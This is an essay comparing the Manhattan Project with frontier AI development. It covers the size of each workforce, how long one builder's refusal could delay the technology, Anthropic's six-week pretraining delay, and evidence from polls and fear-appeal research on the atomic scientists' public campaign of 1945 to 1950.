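The Manhattan Project had 125,310 employees at its peak in June 1944. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, used a once-secret personnel report to show that this figure leaves out most of the people who took part because turnover was so high. The project's contractors hired about 610,000 people by the end of 1946, which is probably the source of the "well over 600,000" in the National Park Service's *Science & Engineering of the Manhattan Project*. Wellerstein excludes those who joined after August 1945 and estimates that about 485,000 people helped make the wartime bombs, or roughly one American in 250. He had to assume an average turnover of 17 per cent a month, and anyone hired twice is counted as two people.

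Most Manhattan Project workers built or ran factories. At Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington State, a fifth of the construction workers left in an average month, and three resigned for every one dismissed. The reasons listed in the personnel report include illness, a better job, bad working conditions and the draft, but not objections to the bomb. Few workers knew enough to object. Bill Wilcox, who worked at Oak Ridge, asked at his job interview what he would be doing and learned only that it was secret, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Why Join the Manhattan Project?*.

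Knowledge of the Manhattan Project's real purpose went a little beyond the officials and top scientists to whom the Nuclear Museum limits it, since Oppenheimer let the scientists at Los Alamos discuss their work freely. But the contractors at Los Alamos employed a couple of thousand people at most, who barely show up on Wellerstein's chart of the project's whole workforce. Soldiers with technical training added another 1,800 by August 1945. Counting the scientists in Chicago and elsewhere, the people who understood what they were making probably numbered a few thousand, or about one in a hundred of those who worked on the project.

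Only one organisation, the Manhattan Project, could have finished a bomb in 1945. *Reflections on "Making the Atomic Bomb"*, a Windows on Theory essay on Rhodes's history, points out that physicists in Germany, France, the Soviet Union, Japan, Britain and the United States independently saw the possibility after the discovery of fission in 1938. The other countries lacked the industry and the people. In *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, Martin and Halina explain that refugees from Central Europe had joined a strong new generation of American physicists, and that the war then let the government put almost all of the most relevant experts to work on one goal. The German project was nowhere near a working weapon when the war ended, and Britain had merged its effort with the American one. The Soviet programme, which by some estimates eventually used about 600,000 people, was still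 four years from a test.

### The builders of AI

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind together probably employ somewhat more than ten thousand people. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic alone has recruited thousands. The Manhattan Project employed far more, but that figure includes the people who built the plants. A fair comparison would also count everyone who makes the chips and builds the data centres for AI.

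Far more AI researchers than Manhattan Project workers understand what they are working towards, because their employers announce it in public. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI might soon advance faster than people can understand or control it, whereas Szilard's petition had 70 signatures. If people must know what they are refusing in order to refuse it, many more could refuse now than in 1945.

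The three companies lead the field, but Meta and SpaceX's AI division also train large models. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot publish the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

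| | Manhattan Project | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People employed | 125,310 at the peak, and about 485,000 in all up to August 1945 | Probably more than 10,000 at the three leading labs, without chipmakers or data centre builders |
| People who understood the purpose | Probably a few thousand | Nearly all the technical staff |
| Organisations able to finish the product | One in 1945, and a second in 1949 | Three in the lead, others close behind them, and Chinese developers rarely more than a year behind |

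### What happens if one builder stops

How long one refusal delays a technology depends more on the time between builders than on how many there are. Suppose the leading builder would finish at time t₁ and the next at time t₂. If the leader gives up and nothing else changes, the technology arrives at t₂, a delay of t₂ − t₁. If the leader only pauses, the delay is the length of the pause or t₂ − t₁, whichever is shorter. If a builder who is not in the lead stops, the technology still arrives at t₁.

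The United States tested its first bomb on 16 July 1945 and the Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949, so an American refusal would have delayed the bomb by just over four years. If a frontier lab's nearest rival is three months behind, the lab can delay AI by three months at most. On these figures, the United States could have delayed the bomb about sixteen times as long as one AI company can delay AI.

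This difference comes from how far apart the builders are, not from how many there are. Two labs a week apart can replace each other almost perfectly, even if no one else in the world can do the work. If several builders stop together, the delay lasts until the first remaining builder would finish. If every American company stopped, Amodei's figures suggest a delay of no more than about 6 to 12 months. If the Chinese developers stopped too, the calculation would give no upper limit on the delay.

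One person's refusal usually achieves much less than a company's. Hanford lost a fifth of its construction workers every month and still delivered its plutonium. As far as anyone knows, Joseph Rotblat's departure didn't delay the bomb by even a day, and Hinton thinks AI would have arrived a week or two later without him. Leading scientists are harder to replace as a group. Windows on Theory compares the talent at Los Alamos to a critical mass, because the project depended on brilliant people exchanging ideas in one place. If fifty of the best had left together in 1943, the bomb might well not have been ready before the war ended.

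A short delay can matter a great deal if something else is about to happen. A three-month delay would have moved the bombing of Hiroshima to early November 1945, after the planned start of the American invasion of Japan. By then the war might have been over, or it might have become much bloodier. The calculation gives only the length of a delay, so someone deciding whether to refuse also has to consider what people would do with the time.

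### Spying, shared ideas and imitation

The date of the first Soviet test, in 1949, depended partly on the American project, although the second builder's date has been treated as fixed so far. Soviet spies, chiefly the physicist Klaus Fuchs, passed on details such as the implosion mechanism. Windows on Theory reports Rhodes's estimate that this probably saved the Soviet programme two years. The bombing of Hiroshima then led Stalin to increase the programme's resources massively. Without an American project to copy and fear, the Soviet test would probably have come in 1951 or later, so a refusal might have delayed the bomb by well over four years.

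Windows on Theory is nevertheless skeptical of pauses. It argues that without the Manhattan Project, the bomb would have come several years later, but several countries would probably have built it at about the same time. A pause in AI could likewise let rivals catch up, so that they all have similar capabilities at once. This is a real drawback, though the essay admits that it is hard to tell in advance whether such a crowded race would be better or worse. The argument also assumes that nothing useful would happen during the extra years. For people who think researchers need time to learn how to control AI, several years would be a large gain.

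Ideas spread between AI companies too. Researchers publish papers and change jobs, and a developer can train a model on a better model's answers, a technique called distillation. If the leader stopped, the followers would have less to copy, so they would reach the same point later than their current position suggests. But a lab that closed would also release skilled staff and scarce chips that its rivals would want. It is hard to say which effect would be larger.

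Restraint might also spread, which Amodei calls the "Race to the Top". When a candidate picks Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few do, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. If rivals copied a pause in the same way, the leader would gain more time than calculated. But his evidence is his own hiring experience, and a company can adopt many safety practices more easily than it can give up months of training.

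Competition spreads in the same way. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's example leads other companies to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices. He considers even Anthropic's practices badly inadequate. Amodei partly concedes the point, writing that a leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, but that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

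A recent exchange between Anthropic and OpenAI shows how far imitation has gone. In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published a graph of his company's pretraining loss. In pretraining, the first stage of making a language model, the model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. Pachocki proposed that developers commit to common limits, based on this and other measurements, and cross each limit only when they have become better at understanding and monitoring AI. On 4 December Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, answered with his own company's graph in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed the idea of shared measures but warned that the loss does not reflect the later stage of training, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems.

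In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think such limits would help, but less than other ways of slowing down, partly because a company could game the measure. Still, labs rarely publish this kind of data, and in this case one lab did so within weeks of its rival. Publishing graphs is a much smaller sacrifice than delaying a model, so the exchange is only weak evidence that restraint would spread.

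### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, in a sequel to his September essay on slowing AI down, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company had decided that the next generation required better security, to protect the model's weights (the trained parameters a thief would need to copy it), and better alignment, to make its behaviour more reliable. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic would extend it if necessary, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

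Amodei considers six weeks very substantial in a race this close. But he calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology will bring great benefits, and that it is possible to build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that safe development was not possible.

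The next day, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, published modelling which suggests that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The estimate assumes that Anthropic continues its research and development in the meantime, and the forecasters think it is slightly too low.

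The simple calculation gives a maximum delay of 42 days, and the forecast is only 5 to 7 per cent of that. The forecast could be this low even without rivals, because Anthropic's researchers can go on improving their methods and existing models while the big training run waits. The run that starts in January can use what they have learned, so this other work largely replaces the work the company has put off.

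Amodei also announced another measure, which the forecasters expect to do more. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. He suggests that the law should require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that the 14-day wait, if companies kept to it the whole time AI was taking over AI research, would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. All these estimates are medians of wide ranges.

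In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) calculated that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait by 126. The delays are limited because researchers would keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. They used the AI Futures Project's own forecasting model, so their results do not independently confirm Lifland's.

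We can't check the estimate of 2 to 3 days, because we can't observe a world in which Anthropic did not wait. The forecasters also want AI research paused as soon as possible and an international agreement to slow it down, so they have some reason to find a voluntary delay inadequate. A reader commenting on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might just have finished pretraining other models and might have planned to spend those weeks on the later stages anyway.

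The estimate also covers only when dangerous capabilities arrive. Amodei's main aim was better security and alignment, which could matter more than a few days' delay. If spying saved the Soviet Union two years, better security would have delayed the Soviet bomb by far longer than a six-week pause at Los Alamos. Better protection of Anthropic's model weights might likewise keep a rival from catching up by theft.

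For the same reason, the estimate is of little use for predicting what an outright refusal would achieve. Anthropic rescheduled one stage of its work and kept its researchers busy. If it closed, or permanently stopped making more capable models, the effect would depend much more on what its rivals did.

### Scarce chips and few leaders

Anyone with suitable hardware can download an open-weight model and alter it, but very few organisations can train a new frontier model, which takes vast numbers of advanced chips and billions of dollars. In 2024 Klyman and Piliero wrote that the United States and China controlled more than two-thirds of the world's computing power for AI. Chip production is even more concentrated. Nvidia designs most of the chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print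 their finest patterns.

The claim that the bomb had few builders and AI has many is exaggerated. Many people can misuse a finished model, but far fewer can make the next one. Because the leading developers are only months apart, their small number does not make any one of them harder to replace. It does make an agreement easier, because fewer parties have to sign it and governments can enforce it by controlling the supply of chips.

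American and British leaders tried something similar with uranium, setting out to control as much of the world's supply as possible, including the Shinkolobwe mine in the Belgian Congo, which had by far the richest ore. The Soviet Union found enough elsewhere, much of it in Eastern Europe. An essay on Windows on Theory suggests another reason such controls may weaken. Much of the Manhattan Project's cost came from its hurry, and after the war many countries could start their own programmes, or come close to a bomb, for far less money. The essay predicts that AI will also become cheaper to build.

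Scarce chips can therefore help to gain time, but probably not indefinitely. Lifland thinks that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, so an agreement between countries is likely to be necessary. The AI company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* similarly wrote that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together, but did not threaten to stop work if it refused.

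### When staff act together

The staff of an AI company can make such a threat because the company's main asset is its researchers, and it could not survive losing nearly all of them. OpenAI's staff did so successfully in 2023. On 17 November the board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them, unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman. He returned within five days, and most of the board's members left.

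The revolt is weaker evidence that a strike over safety would work. The employees wanted their chief executive back, and many stood to make money from a share sale that the crisis had put in doubt. Their threat was easy to carry out, and could frighten the board, because Microsoft would have let them continue the same work without OpenAI. Researchers who wanted to slow AI down would have to refuse such offers, and if they all worked at one company, its rivals would soon do the work they had refused. To delay AI by more than a few months, they would need colleagues at other labs to join them, in China as well as in the United States.

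The physicists had some of this power after the war, though they hardly organised to use it. More than 10,000 people left the Manhattan Project in September 1945, many from the Oak Ridge plants, and its workforce kept shrinking until late 1946. Wellerstein attributes the decline to uncertainty about the future and to the slowness of Congress. Most of the scientists who left simply wanted to return to their universities. But the government had only about nine bombs in mid-1946, and it still needed physicists to improve its bombs and run its laboratories. This need probably helped the physicists get a hearing in Congress.

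Atomic scientists had no veto over the hydrogen bomb. In October 1949 a committee of scientific advisers led by Oppenheimer recommended against a crash programme to build it, but Truman ordered the work to go ahead in January 1950. Enough physicists agreed to join, and the United States tested the bomb in November 1952.

AI researchers may have less time to use their power. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that AI will probably reach the level of a superhuman researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the best human team in the world without it. The forecast may be wrong, and they had until recently expected this to take longer. But if it is even roughly right, a threat to resign that could stop a frontier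 lab's work in 2026 might barely interrupt it in 2028. No machine could have taken over the physicists' research when they went back to their universities in 1946.

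## Polls and the results of the fear campaign of 1945 to 1950

Few of the physicists who wanted international control of the bomb threatened to stop working. Instead, they tried to persuade voters, largely by frightening them. The historian Paul Boyer concluded that this backfired because frightened Americans came to want a bigger arsenal. Polls from the time support only part of his argument.

### What the scientists told the public

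The office manager of the Atomic Scientists of Chicago advised a speaker, "Scare them a little, and incidentally give them some scientific background" (Boyer, *Fallout*, 1998). Harold Urey began his January 1946 article in Collier's magazine, "I write this to frighten you. I'm a frightened man, myself." Higinbotham told readers of the New York Times Magazine that if another war came, they would know that they and their houses might disappear in the next second. Scientists' groups also helped to write radio programmes. Early in 1946, a Chicago station broadcast one about an atomic attack on the city, after which nobody tried to identify or bury the dead. At the end of the script, Chicago "was simply closed" and troops let no one return.

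Magazine editors needed little encouragement to publish frightening accounts of atomic war. Life had already published "The 36-Hour War" in November 1945, with a drawing of Manhattan in ruins. In 1947 a Reader's Digest article about an imagined attack on New York put the dead and missing at 389,101, including looters shot by the National Guard and people crushed as they fled.

The movement's best-known publication was *One World or None*, a 1946 paperback that cost a dollar. It sold 100,000 copies, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Revisiting One World or None* (2007). Einstein, Bohr, Oppenheimer and Szilard were among the contributors. TIME's *World War III Preview* reported the book's estimate that a single bomb exploding above Gramercy Park in Manhattan would kill 300,000 people. The radar expert Louis Ridenour explained why no defence could stop enough of the bombs,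 and Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz thought that almost any industrial country could start making them in about five years. Edward Condon warned that a saboteur could hide one under the counter of a sweet shop, and that the United States would have to become a police state to guard against this.

These messages expressed dread but not despair, because they proposed a remedy. According to Boyer, the scientists' speeches, articles and broadcasts always ended with a call for international control. Some also offered hope. In a November 1945 statement quoted by Inkstick, scientists at Oak Ridge declared that atomic power could make life "immensely better" if the world adopted controls "with teeth".

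However, the scientists disagreed about what those controls should be. Some wanted a United Nations agency to run the dangerous parts of the atomic industry. Urey wanted a world government, and Einstein proposed an international army. It was also unclear what ordinary people should do. In *How Einstein, Oppenheimer and Other Scientists Failed to Convince Americans*, Melillo describes the announcements that the movement placed on popular radio shows from late summer 1946, with the advertising industry's help. One told listeners to read the newspapers and form discussion groups. Another said that ignorance about the atom was a keg of dynamite and that listeners were sitting on it. The scientists could not raise the money for a pamphlet that explained more.

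Melillo blames the campaign's failure partly on this lack of a clear request. Einstein had argued that scientists had to take the facts to the village square because America's decision would be made there. But the American public could at most press its own government to negotiate, and had no way to make Stalin admit inspectors.

### What Americans told interviewers in 1946

The best evidence of how the public responded comes from a nationwide survey in the summer of 1946. The Social Science Research Council proposed it, and the Carnegie Corporation and the Rockefeller Foundation paid for it. Interviewers surveyed people in June and August, before and after the US Navy tested two atomic bombs on a fleet of empty ships at Bikini Atoll. Some interviewers asked short polling questions, while others held longer interviews in which people could explain their answers. Crutchfield, Campbell and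 colleagues (1947) published the results in the 310-page report *Public reaction to the atomic bomb and world affairs*. Eberhart (1947), who worked on the longer interviews, summarised them for the Bulletin.

By August 98 per cent of Americans had heard of the bomb, and hardly anyone doubted its power. They knew much less about the proposed remedy. A third could not say what the United Nations was for, even in terms as general as "to work for peace", and neither could a fifth of those who said they had voted in 1944.

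Interviewers asked people how worried they thought the country was about the bomb, and then how worried they were themselves. Half said they were not worried at all, and many others said they worried very little. Only a quarter admitted to being worried.

Only one in seven of the unworried denied the danger, saying, for example, that nobody else could make the bomb or that it would never be used. The rest mostly gave reasons that would apply to any distant problem: they were busy, worrying would not help, or the matter was for the government and the scientists. One person knew that the bomb could wipe out cities, "but I let the government worry about it". Another was picking apples at a dollar a bushel and saw no need to think about it. A few took comfort in the bomb being so powerful that they would never know it had hit them.

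The public believed some of the scientists' main claims more than others. Most people who gave an answer expected other countries to have the bomb before long. But only a quarter of the public agreed that there was no defence against it, and well over a third thought that the United States would develop one before other countries could make the bomb. They reasoned that scientists clever enough to invent the bomb could also invent a defence.

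Eberhart doubted that repeating the facts would make people much more concerned, because they could accept a fact without changing how they thought. Many said the bomb made peace easier to keep, since other countries would not dare to provoke the United States. Some of the same people said those countries would soon have bombs of their own.

A quarter of people being worried may still have been a lot. We cannot tell how much the scientists had added to that worry, because nobody had asked the same question before their campaign began. People may also have understated their fear to a stranger. The survey came after Urey's article and *One World or None* but before the radio announcements, so it cannot measure the effect of the announcements. It does show that most Americans were not living in terror of the bomb a year after Hiroshima, when the campaign was well under way.

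Many of the people who didn't worry about the bomb were reasoning sensibly from what they believed. In *Atomic War or Peace* (1947), Einstein conceded that it was perhaps better to forget a danger that nobody could avert. He thought this one could be averted, but people who felt powerless to affect it had little reason to dwell on it.

### Support for talks, and for keeping the secret

Polls on international control gave very different results depending on the wording. Melillo notes that in October 1945 only 17 per cent of Americans wanted the United Nations Security Council to control the making of atomic bombs. Yet that winter more than 70 per cent supported the general idea of negotiating international control, according to Graham's *The Politics of Failure* (1989). His chapter on international control draws on 35 national and four state surveys.

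The word "secret" explains much of the difference. In every survey from August 1945 to October 1946, most people opposed sharing the atomic secret with the United Nations or any other country. They also rejected proposals that combined sharing the secret with something popular, such as inspection. Eberhart found that most opponents of United Nations control thought it meant giving the secret to foreigners. The scientists had said from the start that there was no secret to keep. Many people accepted that other countries would soon have the bomb but still wanted to guard the secret.

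Graham also found that opinion was mostly stable between 1945 and 1950, though some answers changed. The table lists his findings, several as ranges because he grouped the results.

| Opinion | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Supported talks on international control | 70–79% in the winter of 1945–46 | 60–69% in October 1949, just after news of the Soviet test, and 50–59% in June 1950 |
| Opposed building more atomic bombs | 48% in October 1945 | About 25% in November 1946 |
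| Thought talks had a good chance of success | About a third in early 1947 | Under 15% in October 1947 |
| Expected the Soviet Union to cooperate with the United States | High 40s on average from July 1942 to September 1945 | Low 20s on average from February 1947 to 1949 |

The questions about building bombs varied, so the direction of that change is more reliable than its size. In 1947, a slim majority still supported a halt in production when interviewers presented it as part of an international agreement.

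Americans stopped believing that the scientists' remedy would work, though they never turned against it in principle. This loss of belief was closer to despair, as the term is used here, than anything in the scientists' own messages, but it concerned one solution rather than survival.

### How the Baruch Plan failed

The remedy had its best chance in 1946. In March a committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, with Oppenheimer as its main scientific adviser, proposed an international authority that would own uranium mines and run the dangerous plants. Countries could still do safer work themselves. Inspectors who found a nation running a dangerous plant would know at once that it was breaking the rules.

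Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations in June. Baruch added that countries that broke the rules must face certain punishment, and that no great power could use its veto to escape it. The United States would keep its bombs until the system was working, but the Soviet Union wanted them destroyed first. At the end of December, ten members of the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet Union then blocked it, and the talks continued without result until after the Soviet test of 1949.

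Graham argues that American public opinion and British pressure forced a reluctant administration to open these talks. If so, the scientists' campaign may have achieved something, although he does not separate its effect from Hiroshima's. But Baruch's team was also thinking about public opinion. Lilienthal recorded Oppenheimer's impression that the team had no hope of agreement and was talking about preparing Americans for a Russian refusal. When a colleague suggested ending the talks, Baruch answered that they must go on "until the people generally come to the opinion we have".

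The scientists could not have saved the plan by persuading more Americans. Stalin already had his own bomb programme and had good reason to distrust an arrangement that left the United States with the only bombs for years. A less demanding American offer might have done better, but Stalin might have refused that too. A calmer campaign would also have needed Stalin's agreement, so the failure of international control is weak evidence that frightening people was a mistake.

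### Doubts about fear

Some people had objected to the scientists' methods during the campaign. Niels Bohr wanted more emphasis on what nations could gain by cooperating. The New York minister Harry Emerson Fosdick thought fear was the wrong motive, and said in a radio sermon that nobody was ever frightened into real brotherhood or peace. The critic Lewis Mumford expected people to grow numb, and complained in 1946 that the louder the scientists shouted, the less he could hear them.

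Lilienthal, by then chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, warned in 1947 that people who were scared out of their wits could not think. In February 1950 Bethe, Seitz, Szilard and the chemist Harrison Brown discussed the hydrogen bomb on NBC radio, and the Bulletin printed the broadcast as *The Facts About the Hydrogen Bomb* (Bethe, Brown and colleagues, 1950). They raised the possibility that radiation from such weapons could kill everyone on earth. Lilienthal replied, as TIME reported in *Cult of Doom*, that headline after headline about doom had left Americans confused and helpless, and that this suited the communists. He had a reason to prefer good news, since his job had included promoting the peaceful uses of atomic energy, and he gave no evidence about what the public felt.

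By then the scientists had less of a remedy to offer. The Federation of American Scientists' *The H-Bomb Crisis* (1950) records its call for a new commission to find a way out of the deadlock, perhaps without international ownership. The federation was mostly asking others to find a remedy. Truman replied that the Baruch Plan was as good as on the day it was written and that there was no use "getting all steamed up". Twelve physicists, including Bethe and Allison, made a narrower proposal, asking the United States to promise never to use a hydrogen bomb unless an enemy used one first.

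Eugene Rabinowitch, who had helped lead the campaign, gave the harshest verdict. In a Bulletin editorial of January 1951, he called the American people "half-educated" because they had learned how terrible the bomb was but not that diplomacy was the best way to escape it. Scientists had tried to frighten people into being rational, he wrote, and had driven many into "abject fear or blind hatred". His willingness to blame himself makes the verdict more credible. But he was writing at a very bad moment, when Chinese troops were driving American forces back in Korea and some Americans were calling for atomic attacks.

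### Did the campaign help to build the arsenal?

Boyer builds on Rabinowitch's editorial, noting that Americans overwhelmingly supported Truman's decision in January 1950 to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb. He argues that they had come to see safety in having more and bigger weapons than anyone else. In one place he says only that the campaign probably increased support for stockpiling, but elsewhere he says that the arms race and the anti-Soviet mood of the early Cold War were rooted in the terror the scientists had cultivated. He first published the argument in 1986, after hearing the antinuclear campaigner Helen Caldicott describe the deaths of children in a future nuclear war. Her talk reminded him of sermons about hell from his boyhood, which had produced tearful conversions and, later, resentment.

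His claim about the arms race goes too far. Truman decided to pursue the hydrogen bomb after a mostly secret debate among officials and advisers. On the day he announced his decision, one society of scientists telegraphed him to ask that he wait for a public discussion. The British government secretly decided to build an atomic bomb in 1947, and Stalin did not need pressure from frightened voters to build one. All three governments would very probably have armed themselves even if Urey had written nothing.

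The more modest claim, that the campaign increased public support for the arsenal, is harder to judge. Opposition to building bombs fell by about half during 1946, while the scientists were busiest, as Boyer would expect. But trust in the Soviet Union was falling too. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Making the H-Bomb* attributes the American atomic build-up to Soviet hostility, including a speech by Stalin in early 1946, the communist coup in Czechoslovakia in February 1948 and the blockade of Berlin that June. Either explanation fits the polls, as does a mixture of the two, and we can't know what Americans would have thought by 1950 if the physicists had kept quiet.

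The scientists were also not the only source of fear. Soon after the bombings, an essay in the University of Chicago Magazine predicted "a period of anxiety and fear". And most people were less afraid than Boyer's argument suggests. In 1951, when the Soviet Union had atomic bombs and the United States was fighting in Korea, 42 per cent of Americans still told Gallup they would feel safe in their own community during an atomic war.

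The public's reaction to the Soviet test is rough evidence that fear did not mainly make people want more weapons. If it had, support for control should have fallen after Truman announced the test in September 1949. Graham found that support for talks rose above 60 per cent in October, and so did willingness to stop making bombs as part of an agreement. Support for talks had fallen back by the following June, though more than half the public still wanted them. Many Americans evidently wanted an agreement and, until there was one, the bigger bomb, which was much the same as their government's policy.

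The polls fit Rabinowitch's phrase "half-educated" better than Boyer's picture of terror. Nearly everyone knew that the bomb was uniquely powerful, but a third of the public did not know what the United Nations did. People could conclude, without being frightened, that their country should have as many of these weapons as possible. If so, the campaign may still have done harm, but the harm would have come from teaching people about the bomb's power without teaching them enough about the United Nations, rather than from frightening them too much.

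The movement's decline also had causes unrelated to its message. Many scientists were tired by 1947. Drueding adds that the movement had begun to purge itself of suspected communists as early as the summer of 1946, when the committee that ran its public information work dismissed its head, Daniel Melcher.

### The case that the warnings restrained governments

The movement won civilian control of atomic energy, though Boyer considers that control more apparent than real. Lawrence Wittner, a historian of the disarmament movement, credits it and its successors with much more. In a talk summarised in the Wilson Center's *Confronting the Bomb*, he argued that waves of protest led directly to changes in policy, from Truman's interest in the Baruch Plan to the test ban of 1963. He also argued that public opinion helped to sustain a taboo against using nuclear weapons first. In *The Nuclear Taboo*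 (2007), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald similarly counts antinuclear campaigners among the people who made the weapons seem unacceptable. An encyclopedia article, *Nuclear Protest Movements*, also credits the early campaigners with making the bomb harder to use again, even as they lost members and influence.

A poll from the Korean War gives this some support. In August 1950, with American troops in retreat, Gallup found 60 per cent of Americans against using the atomic bomb in Korea and 28 per cent in favour. Five years earlier, 85 per cent had approved of its use on Japan. The two polls are not directly comparable, because people in 1945 were approving something that had apparently ended a war, and the Korean poll was taken before China entered the fighting. Still, a public feeling "blind hatred" would probably have favoured using the bomb in Korea.

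Wittner's argument has the same weakness as Boyer's, because protest and policy can change together for other reasons. In Korea, American leaders also had to consider their allies, a shortage of good targets and the risk of a wider war. At Wittner's talk, the retired arms negotiator Stan Riveles agreed that he and his colleagues had responded to the movement every day, but said officials also worked to change public opinion. He said that when the Reagan administration proposed removing all medium-range missiles from Europe, it expected the Soviet Union to refuse and wanted to win support for deploying American ones.

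Boyer and Wittner could both be partly right. Someone who believes a weapon is uniquely terrible may want to own it but never use it. The United States went on to build tens of thousands of nuclear weapons and has not used one in war since 1945.

### An enemy to arm against

Fear of atomic war could increase support for the arsenal because people had someone to arm against. The scientists asked Americans to fear the bomb, but the Soviet Union was easier to fear, and a larger stockpile seemed to offer protection. The scientists' preferred remedy required trusting the Soviets. As that trust fell, the remedy looked less realistic and the weapons more necessary.

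Fear of fallout in the 1950s had a different result. Boyer writes that it was crucial to the pressure for the 1963 test ban. More American testing could not protect anyone from radioactive milk, since American tests helped cause the contamination. The treaty also required less trust than the Baruch Plan, because each side could detect the other's atmospheric tests from a distance. This is only one comparison, and the Cuban missile crisis also helped bring about the treaty. But it suggests that the effect of fear depends on whether people think more of the feared technology would make them safer.

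Many Americans think the United States should stay ahead of China in AI. The commission that called in 2024 for a new Manhattan Project wanted the United States to reach advanced AI first. Amodei fears what AI might do but still argues against a halt, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to get ahead. A voter who hears that AI will give its owners enormous power may reasonably conclude that the owners should be American. Warnings about Chinese cyberattacks or AI weapons could therefore increase support for building AI faster, much as Boyer thinks warnings about the bomb did for building bombs.

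Fear of losing control of AI is more like fear of fallout. If nobody can control a superintelligent system, having an American company build it doesn't make Americans any safer. People who see the danger this way have no reason to want a faster race unless they think the leader would use its lead to be careful.

However, people may not separate the two fears. In 1950 the Federation of American Scientists argued that the hydrogen bomb threatened the United States more than any other country, because no city was a better target than New York. The public supported building it anyway. Someone today could fear uncontrollable AI and still want their own country to have it first, just as many people in 1946 expected the secret to spread and still wanted to keep it.

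## Experiments on frightening messages

The polls cannot show whether the physicists' warnings made Americans want a bigger arsenal, as Boyer believed, because trust in the Soviet Union was falling at the same time. Experiments can separate such causes. If researchers decide at random who receives a frightening message, any later difference between the groups that is too large to be chance must come from the message. Psychologists have run such experiments since the 1950s, mostly on health, and on average a frightening message makes people somewhat more likely to follow its advice. This seems to count against Boyer, but the experiments usually measured whether people followed one piece of advice, whereas Americans in the 1940s could choose between a treaty and more bombs.

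### How fear can end in denial

In psychology, a fear appeal is a message that tries to change behaviour by describing a threat. By the early 1990s, many studies had found that more frightening messages persuaded more people, but others had found that they persuaded fewer. To explain this, Witte proposed the extended parallel process model in *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals* (1992). The model builds on the psychologist Howard Leventhal's 1970 distinction between controlling a danger and controlling one's fear of it.

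A person who hears a warning first judges how serious the threat is and whether it could happen to them. If the threat seems small, they ignore the message without considering the remedy. If it seems large, they become afraid and then judge efficacy, which has two parts. Response efficacy is the belief that the recommended action works, and self-efficacy is the belief that one can carry it out.

People who think the remedy works and that they can carry it out try to control the danger by following the advice. Otherwise, they control their fear instead, and may deny the risk, stop thinking about it or decide that the speaker is exaggerating. ORAU's *Extended Parallel Processing Model (EPPM)* concludes that a health warning can backfire if it does not explain how to reduce the risk.

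Suppose a voter hears that AI may kill her and everyone she knows within ten years, and that nobody knows how to prevent it. She will forget the message if she finds it absurd. If she believes it, she will be frightened, with nothing she can do about it. According to Witte's model, she will then probably look for a reason to stop believing it, such as the many earlier predictions of doom that did not come true.

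Now suppose the same warning ends by asking her to call her senator, who is undecided, in support of a bill before Congress that would stop companies from releasing a model until independent inspectors had found it safe. The warning includes the office's telephone number. She can easily make the call, so her self-efficacy is high. Response efficacy is harder to establish, because she has to believe both that her call might sway the senator and that the law would make her safer even if other countries went on building. If she doubts either, she may still choose to suppress her fear.

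The physicists' radio campaign had the same weakness, since forming a discussion group was easy but seemed unlikely to achieve much. People who told interviewers in 1946 that worrying would not help may have been suppressing their fear, as the model predicts, or may have felt little to begin with. They could give the same answer in either case, so polls can hardly refute the model. Experimenters could distinguish the two by measuring fear directly, but most have not.

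### What the pooled experiments found

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), the main meta-analysis of this research, pooled the results of 127 articles covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. It compared people given a frightening message with people given a milder one or none, and recorded whether their attitudes, intentions or behaviour moved in the direction the message recommended.

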